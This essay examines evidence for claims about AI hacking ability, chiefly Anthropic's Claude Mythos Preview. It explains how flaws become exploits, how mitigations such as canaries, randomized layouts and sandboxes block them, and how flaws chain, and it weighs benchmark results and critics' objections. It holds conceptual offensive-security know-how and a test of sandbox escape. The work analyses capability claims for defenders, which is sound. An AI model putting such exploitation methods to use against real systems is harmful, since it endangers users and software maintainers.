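# Evidence for claims about AI cyber-offense: benchmarks, peer review, and the difference between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

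## What a claim about AI hacking ability asserts

How well AI systems can attack software became a public question on 7 April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic decided not to release the language model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers, governments and security firms all make claims of this kind, and most readers cannot rerun the tests behind them, but they can work out what each claim asserts. "This model can hack" may mean that the model spotted a mistake in a program's code, or that someone used it to break into a thousand companies, and evidence of the first falls far short of showing the second.

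### The vocabulary

A hypothetical photo viewer can illustrate most of the terms. It reserves space for a 100-character caption but never checks whether the caption in a file is longer.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its security rules forbid. The definition in *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the handling of such flaws, also covers bad settings and design decisions as well as coding mistakes. A *proof of concept* is an input that shows the vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the program. Here it could be a photo with a 10,000-character caption that crashes the viewer. An *exploit* turns the vulnerability into a security breach, for instance a photo whose overlong caption makes the viewer run a program the sender chose.

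The flaw is a *zero-day* while the viewer's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker doesn't know about it. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an *N-day*, which is publicly known but still present on every computer that hasn't been updated. N-days are often no less dangerous than zero-days. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the fix itself can help an attacker find the flaw, since comparing the program before and after shows what changed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier.

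A *CVE* is an entry in a public catalogue that holds one record per publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. It lets the viewer's maker, a newspaper and a hospital's IT department confirm they are discussing the same bug. IEEE, the engineers' association, put the catalogue at more than 230,000 entries as of 2025. A CVE is not evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

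Many entries also carry a *severity score* from 0 to 10. If the caption flaw let strangers run programs on your computer, it might be rated "high" (7.0 to 8.9) or "critical" (9.0 and up). If it only closed the window, it would score much lower. The US standards institute NIST, which publishes scores for almost all known vulnerabilities, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score is "not a measure of risk". It describes the flaw but leaves out how many people run the software and whether anyone is attacking it. When a software maker announces a vulnerability without giving any details, NIST's analysts assume the worst and enter 10.0, so a 10.0 can reflect missing information rather than a severe flaw.

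A *false positive* is a reported vulnerability that is not real. For example, a tool might flag the missing caption check even though another part of the program already cuts every caption to 100 characters before it reaches that code.

A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so that it can read the photo viewer's code, open a strange photo in it and record what happened. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple scaffold. The model ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then take a file each, starting with the most promising, and run the program to test their guesses. A final copy is asked whether each bug report is "real and interesting".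 So a claim about what "the model" did is nearly always about the model and its scaffold together.

### From a flaw to a widespread attack

A full claim about hacking ability covers five steps:

1. **A flaw is found.** The evidence is a report that points to a place in the code and explains what is wrong there.
2. **The flaw is confirmed as real.** The evidence is a proof of concept that somebody else can run, or an expert's review.
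3. **The flaw is shown to be exploitable.** The evidence is a working exploit, perhaps under easy conditions.
4. **The flaw is exploited with defenses on.** The exploit works against the software as people actually run it, with its mitigations (built-in defenses that make flaws harder to exploit) in place.
5. **The exploit is used against real systems in number.** The evidence is whatever investigators find on victims' machines and networks.

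Where researchers have measured the drop in success from one step to the next, it is large. Even so, people often treat success at one step as proof of success at the next.

Some of the flaws that a model reports prove to be false or overrated when people check them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of a manual check, done mostly by six outside security firms. The reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, of which 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. That is a good record, but more than a third of these flaws were either not real or less serious than the model had rated them. The rate also depends on the code being scanned. In curl, a data-transfer library that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly,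 the same model reported one real, low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Five reports are too few to calculate a rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the 90% applies to other code.

Some flaws are also much easier to confirm than others. The caption flaw is a memory error, and a standard checking tool raises an alarm as soon as the program writes where it shouldn't. Such a tool wouldn't detect a login page letting in the wrong person, because that breaks none of the rules it checks. Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no near-perfect check for flaws of this kind.

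The gap between a confirmed flaw and an exploit can be even wider. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept indicates only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. The clearest case comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026), which reported on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks, the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classed as high-severity. The researchers then spent about $4,000 having the model try several hundred times to turn these vulnerabilities into exploits, and it succeeded in two cases.

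Mythos Preview does far better, but it still produces fewer working exploits than crashes. Xiao and colleagues gave it 18 published security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, and had it attack the unpatched version. It produced a crash for 14 of them and an exploit that ran its own code for 8. On 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, it produced crashes for 18 and full control of the machine for 8. Neither result tests step one, because the patches had already shown the model where to look.

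Defenses thin the numbers again. Both of the Opus 4.6 exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of Firefox's protections, above all the sandbox, which limits the damage that a hijacked web page can do. With Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans the model had not exploited a single one of these, and they credit the kernel's layered defenses. (It did build exploits for an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine, which is an easier place to start from.)

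To attack with an exploit that works in a laboratory, someone still has to find machines that run the vulnerable version, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues list these tasks but did not test them. They do argue, however, that a shortage of experts used to hold up exploit writing more than any other step.

Failure at a step is weak evidence too, because it depends on who tried, with what tools and for how long. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked unexploitable from reading the code because a standard defense should have blocked it. Carlini and colleagues did not notice that the defense left that part of the program uncovered until the model built a working exploit. Human forecasts of exploitability have a similar problem. Microsoft had marked 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited,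 but the model crashed the system with 13 of those and took full control with one of the "unlikely" ones.

A working exploit proves that the underlying flaw is real, but the attacker need not have found that flaw. With an N-day, someone else has already found and published it. A model that is mediocre at discovering flaws could therefore still be dangerous if it is good at exploiting published ones, so it makes sense to judge the two skills separately, as Epoch AI did in its review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large improvement at developing exploits. It was much less sure that the model was better at discovery, because spending on the search had risen along with the number of flaws found.

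### Five kinds of published claim

Published claims about AI and hacking come in roughly five forms, and each can show something different.

- **A count of vulnerabilities found**, such as the 23,019 that Mythos Preview estimated it had found in open-source projects by May 2026, can show that a search turns up many candidate flaws and, if people have checked a sample, about how many are real.
- **A benchmark score**, such as Mythos Preview's 157 successes on the 898 known vulnerabilities of the ExploitGym test, can show how one system compares with another on a fixed set of tasks under the same conditions.
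- **A simulated attack**, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its practice networks, can show that a system is able to link many steps together in an environment built for the purpose.
- **A report of a real attack** can show that somebody succeeded against at least one real target, though seldom how many others tried and failed.
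- **A forecast**, such as the expectation of Cheng and colleagues in May 2026 that models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, can show what informed people expect and why, and becomes evidence about the world only when the date arrives (here, between November 2026 and May 2027).

Claims of the same form can be about different steps. One benchmark gives credit for a crash, which is step two. ExploitGym requires running code on the target, but its standard setting has the defenses switched off, so its scores belong to step three. A single count can also mix steps. The 23,019 are the model's own estimates and cover every severity, while the 1,587 are flaws that people had confirmed. Announcements tend to combine several forms of claim in a few paragraphs. The April 2026 announcement contained a count, a benchmark comparison and a forecast that such abilities would soon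 spread. A reader could reasonably accept any one of these and doubt the other two.

### What depends on the answer

Decisions about releasing a model depend mostly on the middle steps. Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. According to Cheng and colleagues, its researchers were worried that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, and they name this as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. A month before the announcement, Ben Asher and colleagues had argued that Opus 4.6 gave defenders the advantage because it was so much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. If that reasoning is right, a developer who knows only how many flaws its model can find cannot tell whether releasing it favors attackers or defenders. Developers can also give different users different levels of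 access. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has offered its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to qualifying professionals in three tiers.

Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities call for different spending on patching, so an organization that mistakes one kind of result for the other will probably buy the wrong thing. Checking and repairing large numbers of newly found flaws takes staff time. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. According to the security firm VulnCheck, five months into the project 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 202 had been fixed. More reviewers won't solve the problem of quickly exploited N-days, which requires spending on getting finished patches onto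 machines sooner. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of their eight Windows exploits at $15,700, about $2,000 each, and calculate that the model would have finished all eight before Microsoft's managed update service had delivered the patch to any device.

Officials in the US and UK were briefed alongside the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anyone drafting a rule about dangerous hacking ability has to choose which step triggers it. A rule that applies once a model can find vulnerabilities would cover products already on sale, and one that requires many confirmed attacks would apply only after the damage. That leaves exploitation, with and without defenses, where much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, the security writer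 Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that the public could not evaluate Anthropic's decision, partly because the company had not published the model's false-alarm rate. They expect regulation eventually, but until then they want independent audits, funded access for academic researchers and a duty on developers to disclose aggregate performance figures.

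## How a software flaw becomes a working exploit

Exploiting a vulnerability is a different task from finding one, because the attacker has to make the program go wrong in a particular way that benefits them.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien explains the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). A programmer intends a program to be only in certain states, such as "showing a photo" or "waiting for a file name". A bug lets the program enter a state the programmer didn't plan for. The program keeps running its normal code, but on scrambled data, and each further input changes that data in unplanned ways. Dullien calls the result a weird machine, an accidental computer that the attacker operates by sending it inputs. The vulnerability gives the attacker access to this computer, and the exploit is a program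 that runs on it. Because the computer is undocumented, the attacker has to work out what its instructions do before writing a useful exploit.

Dullien's example is a tiny program that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one only in return for its password. He wrote one version that keeps the secrets in a plain table and another that keeps them in linked lists, where each entry holds the location of the next. He then assumed that an attacker could flip any one bit of the stored data at any moment. In the linked-list version, one flip is enough to steal someone else's secret. For the table version, Dullien proved that the flip gives no real advantage, because an attacker without it could do as well in at most 10,000 extra steps. Both versions do the same job and have the same fault, so someone who finds the fault still doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

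### From a crash to control of the program

The gap between finding and exploiting is usually widest for memory errors, such as the missing caption check in the photo viewer. People can often spot these errors by reading the source code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as depending on the program as it runs: where each piece of data sits in memory, what the processor holds at a given instant, and which inputs satisfy several tight constraints at once. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks the work into 16 abilities that can each be checked separately, though four stages are enough for the photo viewer.

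The first is a crash. The overlong caption overwrites neighboring memory, and the viewer closes when it later tries to use the damaged data. To get this far, the attacker has to understand the file format and how a caption reaches the unchecked code. Stopping the program is a nuisance in a photo viewer, but it can be all an attacker needs to do to a server. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that only lets an attacker cause a crash. It is still serious, because anyone who can connect to the machine can bring it down repeatedly.

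After finding a crash, the attacker tries to turn it into a *primitive*, a limited ability that they can build on. Here it might be the ability to choose which bytes are written to the memory next to the caption. The attacker needs to know how the program and the operating system arrange data, since overwriting the neighboring memory is useless unless it holds something valuable. Some flaws never get past this stage. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes past the end of a buffer (a space that the program sets aside for data). Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this into an exploit.

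At the third stage, the attacker can read and write memory much more freely. Programs constantly store *pointers*, which are the addresses of other data. If the spilled caption changes a pointer, the viewer will then read from or write to the wrong place, perhaps one the attacker chose. *SoK* (2013), a survey of memory attacks and defenses by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes this as a loop in which one memory error produces further errors. An attacker who goes round the loop successfully can read the program's secrets and change its data at will. That requires detailed knowledge of the target, so someone who knows the internals of one browser may have to start again with an operating system.

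Some pointers hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who changes one of these can control what the program executes, provided they know the address of something worth running. The final result is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker's code can do anything the viewer has permission to do, such as opening the user's files. Attackers don't always need arbitrary code execution, though. Szekeres and colleagues also describe attacks that change only data, such as the stored value that records whether the current user is an administrator.

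Even then, the exploit may work only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so reliability is critical for exploits that people buy and sell. For one browser flaw, the public exploits depended partly on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex.

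### What the defenses block

Makers of operating systems and browsers assume that some memory errors will always remain, so they add mitigations that interrupt an attack at different points.

A *stack canary* is a random value that a program places between a buffer and the stored address it will return to when the current piece of code finishes. An overflow that runs on to the address has to overwrite the canary first. The program checks the canary before using the address and shuts down if the value has changed, so the attacker only causes a crash. But Szekeres and colleagues point out that canaries don't catch a write that reaches its target without touching the memory in between. Compilers, the tools that turn source code into runnable programs, may also leave canaries out where they seem unnecessary. The code containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, which had looked unexploitable, had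 no canary because the compiler was set to add them only to code with text buffers, and the programmer had declared this buffer as a list of integers.

*Randomized memory layout* places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite a pointer then doesn't know which address to write. To find out, they need to read an address from the running program, which usually requires a second primitive. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits for flaws from 2011 and 2012 that overcame randomization, and all six did so by leaking an address. The same exploits also bypassed a rule that memory holding data cannot run as code, by stringing together pieces of code already in the target.

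A *sandbox* limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. If the photo viewer runs in one, an attacker with full control of the viewer can't touch the rest of the computer. Escaping generally takes another flaw, in either the sandbox or the operating system. V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, has an additional sandbox. It replaces raw addresses with entries in a table, so that a corrupted object doesn't lead directly to memory outside a reserved area.

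Getting past one of these defenses rarely helps with another. A leaked address gives the attacker a target in memory but doesn't get them out of the sandbox, and a write that skips the canary still needs an address. The attacker has to beat every defense on the chosen route, and failing at one usually wastes the work already done. The FreeBSD exploit was comparatively simple because the canary was missing and FreeBSD also didn't randomize the location of its kernel, so the exploit needed no leak.

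Researchers disagree about how well these obstacles will hold up against AI systems. Carlini and colleagues expect defenses that merely make an attack tedious to weaken, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly, but they count randomized memory layout among the hard barriers. Dullien is more doubtful about randomization. He argues that someone who attacks the same program repeatedly may well find methods that work without knowing the exact layout, and he prefers defenses that detect corruption and stop the program at once. The evidence on randomization seems to favor Dullien. Mythos Preview found a place where the Linux kernel deliberately reveals one of its addresses, which was enough to defeat the randomization without any memory error. But the kernel's defenses as a whole stopped the model's remote attacks, so defenses that can be bypassed individually can still work in combination.

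### Flaws that lead nowhere

Many real flaws are of no use to an attacker. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, lists reasons a software supplier can give for declaring a product unaffected by a known vulnerability. One is that the product contains the faulty code but never runs it. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, did not affect applications that used the library only to generate random numbers. A scanner that looks for the faulty version of OpenSSL would still flag those applications.

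Another reason is that the attacker has no influence over the faulty code. CISA's example is a logging routine that runs only when hardware malfunctions. Partial influence may not be enough. If the photo viewer always filled the memory next to the caption with zeros, whatever the attacker put in the file, the attacker could cause damage but not control it.

Often an attacker needs a second flaw to make use of the first. Carlini and colleagues call a write "blind" when the attacker has no matching way to read memory, because under a randomized layout the attacker can change memory but doesn't know what they are changing. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers on the same computer apart. The flaw lets one customer's virtual machine write into the host's memory. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, and could conceivably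 use the flaw as part of a longer attack, but the model failed to produce a working exploit.

In private correspondence with Epoch AI, the ExploitGym team estimated that 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities permit code execution with the standard defenses off. If they are right, about a third of these flaws don't lead to code execution even on an unprotected target, although every one comes with an input that triggers it. The estimate is hard to check, because failing to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that no exploit exists.

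Experts have often been wrong about which flaws can be exploited. Dullien recalls that much of the field was convinced attackers couldn't do anything useful with memory errors in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, or with random bit flips caused by faulty hardware, until somebody did. He proved that one fault was harmless, but in a program small enough to analyze completely, and he considers such statements extremely difficult to make about complex systems. For most software, "unexploitable" therefore means only that nobody has exploited the flaw yet. CISA likewise treats a supplier's "not affected" as an assertion that customers may accept or reject.

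### How minor flaws combine

CISA's guidance leaves out attacks that chain a known flaw to future or unknown ones. This is a large omission, because chaining is how attackers get past several defenses at once. Suppose a photo viewer has three flaws. One reveals a memory address, another lets a caption overwrite a pointer, and the third is a small hole in the sandbox. A reviewer assessing them separately might rate the first as trivial because a memory address isn't sensitive information. The second looks hard to use without an address, and the third is irrelevant unless someone has already taken over the viewer. Together, the three flaws could let an attacker use a photo to take over the computer.

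Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities into a working exploit for the Linux kernel. In another case, researchers worked with the model to extend a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a flaw in the operating system. The resulting web page gave the attacker write access to the operating system's kernel when somebody visited it.

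Severity scores rate flaws one at a time, so a low score is less reassuring when flaws can be chained. According to Epoch AI, two companies with access to Mythos Preview, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that it could combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits, which helped them choose which minor bugs to fix. Chaining also means that dividing the number of exploits by the number of flaws gives only a rough idea of how many flaws are dangerous, since one exploit may use four vulnerabilities and one address leak may serve several exploits. Defenders can break a chain by fixing any one of its flaws, but only until the attacker finds a replacement.

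### Web and logic flaws

Some flaws, once found, take hardly any of this work to exploit. For example, a photo-sharing website might check that visitors have logged in but not that the album they ask for is their own. Anyone who notices the mistake can immediately look at other people's albums. Doing so doesn't involve corrupting memory, so canaries and randomized layouts don't prevent it.

Carlini and colleagues call such mistakes *logic bugs*, which they define as a gap between what the code does and what its security rules require. They report that Mythos Preview found many of them, including a way to bypass a certificate check in a cryptography library. As with the login page that lets in the wrong person, the hard part is confirming the bug, because the album website has a vulnerability only if its owners meant albums to be private.

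Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, let researchers test finding and exploiting a flaw as a single task. Cheng and colleagues gave models the code of 12 contracts and asked them to find a flaw and use it to take the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight attempts at each. Real attackers had already exploited every one of these contracts, so each was known to have an exploitable flaw, and the result does not show how often the model would succeed on smart contracts in general.

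Some web flaws are more complex than the album example. Carlini and colleagues consider flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a site's input fairly similar to memory errors. Still, how much harder a flaw is to exploit than to find depends on the kind of flaw, so results for one kind may not apply to another. Ben Asher and colleagues used Opus 4.6's results on Firefox to argue that the model favored defenders. On websites, the same model might find far fewer flaws but be able to exploit most of them.

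### Exploits as proof

Building exploits also helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that writes good ones can test its own reports before a person reads them. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl saw a small number of false positives from Mythos Preview, although curl's false positives still outnumbered its real flaws. Epoch AI inferred this explanation from what partners reported, and nobody has run a comparison with the model's exploit skill switched off.

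A working exploit also helps settle how serious a flaw is. Wang and colleagues list this among the defensive uses of exploitation, along with prioritizing patches and checking that mitigations work. The maintainer of the photo viewer might doubt that a caption overflow matters until shown a photo that uses it to open the user's files.

A working exploit doesn't always prove that the reported flaw is real, because it may rely on a different one. In the ExploitGym tests, Mythos Preview captured the hidden string 226 times but used the intended vulnerability in only 157 of those cases. Dismissing every report that comes without an exploit would remove nearly all the false positives, but it would also discard many real flaws.

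### Multiplying the stages

This example uses invented numbers to show how many flaws can drop out on the way to a working exploit. Suppose an AI system reports 1,000 memory errors across many programs. Each percentage below is the share of flaws remaining from the previous row.

| Stage | Share that passes (invented) | Flaws left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The flaw is real | 80% | 800 |
| An attacker can reach it with data they control | 50% | 400 |
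| It yields a useful primitive | 30% | 120 |
| The primitive leads to code execution with defenses off | 40% | 48 |
| The exploit also works with defenses on | 25% | 12 |
| The exploit works reliably | 50% | 6 |

The calculation is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6. Although none of the individual rates is tiny, together they eliminate 994 of the 1,000 reports. A newspaper headline that "AI finds 1,000 flaws" and a skeptic's reply that only 0.6% of them matter could both describe this result. The remaining six could still be significant, because an attacker may need only one.

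Doubling any single rate doubles the number of reliable exploits. If a better model got past the defenses half the time instead of a quarter of the time, it would produce 12, the same as if the original model had reported 2,000 flaws of the same quality. Rates that are already high have less room to improve. Replacing every false positive with a real flaw would raise the first rate from 80% to 100%, but the total only from 6 to 7.5. Improvements in different rates multiply, so a model that doubled each of the last three would produce 48 reliable exploits from the same 1,000 reports, even though it would have found only as many vulnerabilities as the original.

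In real tests, success rates can be uneven across the stages of an exploit. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview on 41 known V8 flaws, with the patches supplied. It triggered 37, built a first primitive for 35, got past V8's inner sandbox with 21 and ran its own code with 18. Most of the failures came at the sandbox.

The table should not combine rates from unrelated studies, because each rate applies only to flaws that have passed the row above. An 80% confirmation rate from one study can be multiplied by a 10% exploitation rate from another only if the second study started with flaws like those the first one confirmed. If the second study's researchers picked flaws they already believed to be exploitable, the product would be too high.

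The rates also depend on the kind of flaw. For logic bugs, several of the later stages are almost unnecessary. If each of the last four rates were 90%, with the first two unchanged, the same 1,000 reports would yield about 262 reliable exploits instead of six. The table also treats each flaw separately, but an attacker may be able to combine them. Some of the 280 reachable flaws that yield no useful primitive might still leak a memory address, which could be what an attacker needs to complete one of the 36 exploits that the defenses stopped.

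## Why critics call developers' claims unverifiable, and what peer review adds

Most of what the public knew about Mythos Preview in April 2026 came from Anthropic, which had built the model, tested it and chosen who could use it. Several critics argued that nobody outside the company could verify its claims about the model. They were right about some claims but not others, depending mostly on what Anthropic published.

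### What Anthropic disclosed

The largest claims appeared in the launch post. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that they were preparing to disclose thousands of other serious flaws. They also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by the next morning. The post doesn't give the number of engineers who tried this or how often the model failed.

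Other claims came with numbers. The researchers ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control, on ten programs. The researchers also gave it a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded.

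The post explains in detail a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD (CVE-2026-4747). All three are open source, so an expert can check the explanations against the code. The researchers also reported that the whole OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, and warned that the $50 cost of the one successful run is meaningful only in hindsight.

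On the same day, Anthropic published a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. Seven of its 244 pages cover cybersecurity, including some of the model's failures. For example, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to the model. It also withheld the details of nearly all the flaws, because more than 99% had no patch yet. The post contains no technical description of the browser exploits and doesn't name the virtual machine monitor in which the model found a flaw. Carlini and colleagues concede that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify".

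The developers still had a good reason to rely on zero-days, which are flaws that nobody knew about. A model may have memorized the answer to an older, published flaw, and in a few cases Mythos Preview did refer to exploit walkthroughs that other people had posted. It can't have memorized an unknown flaw. But outsiders can't examine a zero-day until a patch exists, so they have to wait longest to check the evidence that best rules out memorization.

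### What a hash can prove

As a partial solution, Anthropic published 15 cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, in this case 56 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to make two files that share a string.

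Suppose Anthropic has a report on an unpatched browser flaw. It publishes the report's hash in April, from which an attacker can learn nothing useful. After the browser's maker fixes the flaw, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can check whether its hash matches the one from April. If it does, Anthropic must have had the report in April and not changed it since.

The 15 hashes cover browser exploits, the flaw in the virtual machine monitor, a way to bypass a phone's lock screen, flaws in cryptography libraries and several ways for an ordinary user to take over a computer. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the file no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws reported by launch day, that period ended on 20 August 2026, but in April the company was still reporting some of the others. A missing file would be easy to notice, which gives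 Anthropic a reason to keep the promise.

A hash proves very little until its file is public, and Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the files "could be empty". After publication, readers can use the hash to confirm when the file existed, but they still have to test whether the flaw is real and the exploit works, and they have to trust Anthropic that the model did the work without a person's help. Anthropic also chose which files to hash, so 15 good ones would be weak evidence of the quality of several thousand other findings. A hash of the model's complete list of raw findings, made before anyone had checked them, would have been more informative. Anthropic could later have published the list with the false positives marked, so that outsiders could calculate the error rate.

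### The critics' case

Scientists normally test a surprising result by repeating the experiment. Critics first object that almost nobody had the access to do that with Mythos Preview. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic presented the lack of even a limited release for independent evaluation as a public service, when it "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently ...".

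Restricted access also made the outside tests harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some evaluators tested the early version and concluded, correctly, that it was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers then applied that conclusion to the April version, which Epoch AI considers much better at developing exploits.

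Critics also say that developers' claims lack comparisons. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call the published examples a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings on 198 findings, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. Schneier and Lie cite research in which similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported plausible-sounding flaws in already patched code. They also worry that the results may not apply to medical devices or regional banking systems. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as Linux and the major browsers, and most of Anthropic's examples came from software of that kind.

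In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer lists things he would expect from a security lab that the system card lacks: a false-positive rate, named outside testers, and a comparison with existing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Some of what he found missing is in the launch post. He objects that the card's cyber section has no hashes of the evidence, but the post has 15. The post also compares Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models and gives one example of a flaw, in FFmpeg, that fuzzers had missed for years. A fair comparison, though, would give a fuzzer and the model the same code and the same budget.

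The most famous number from the launch of Mythos Preview came from an Anthropic test in which the model turned crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6 had done so twice. According to the system card, the test consisted of 50 groups of crashes with five attempts at each, so Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of attempts. Ottenheimer's best point is that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

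In the two tests together, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Ottenheimer therefore goes too far in concluding that, apart from two lucky finds, it is indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. Its ability was also not confined to two easy cases in later tests on other flaws, such as the 41 in Chrome's V8 engine. The 4.4% does show that 181 counts successful attempts, not different exploits. Even the skeptics Schneier and Lie got this wrong, writing that Mythos turned flaws it had found in Firefox into "181 usable attacks". Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and the exploits worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox.

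The critics also say that Anthropic benefits when people believe its claims. Ottenheimer notes that it priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Opus 4.6, and that it pledged defenders $100 million in credits for its own product and $4 million in donations. Within six days of the launch, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of Wall Street banks to discuss the model. Ottenheimer regards the restricted release as regulatory capture because a private company was deciding which large firms saw dangerous flaws first. Khlaaf thinks the restriction also served Anthropic's "safety first" image.

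Developers' motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that their claims are false. If the system card were only an advertisement, Anthropic probably wouldn't have included the test that produced the 4.4% result.

The writer Cal Newport draws the most sweeping conclusion in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, where he says he would "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently. His own evidence shows how hard that standard is to apply. Like Ottenheimer and Schneier, he relies on an experiment by AISLE, an AI security startup, in which eight small, cheap models all detected the FreeBSD flaw. A reader commented below the article that AISLE had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and quoted AISLE's warning that the results were an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully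 autonomous search. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because a second report he cited was about the same one. The experiment therefore shows that cheap models can recognize the flaw when given the code that contains it, whereas Mythos Preview had to search hundreds of files to find it.

### Which objections the replies meet

Anthropic's main reply is that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. This justifies withholding technical details, at least until the patches are out, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't publish its false-alarm rate, which wouldn't help attackers. In May, Anthropic did publish an accuracy rate from its manual check. But Ottenheimer points out in flyingpenguin's *Mythos Glasswing Board Brief* (2026) that this rate covers only the findings people had checked, less than 8% of the total.

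A defender of Anthropic could also say that a system card isn't a journal paper. It is meant to explain a release decision on the day of the release, which a long outside review would prevent. This seems a fair excuse for the missing comparison with fuzzers, which would have been a research project in itself, but it hardly justifies not naming the outside testers. The same difference means that others shouldn't cite a system card as though it had the standing of a journal paper.

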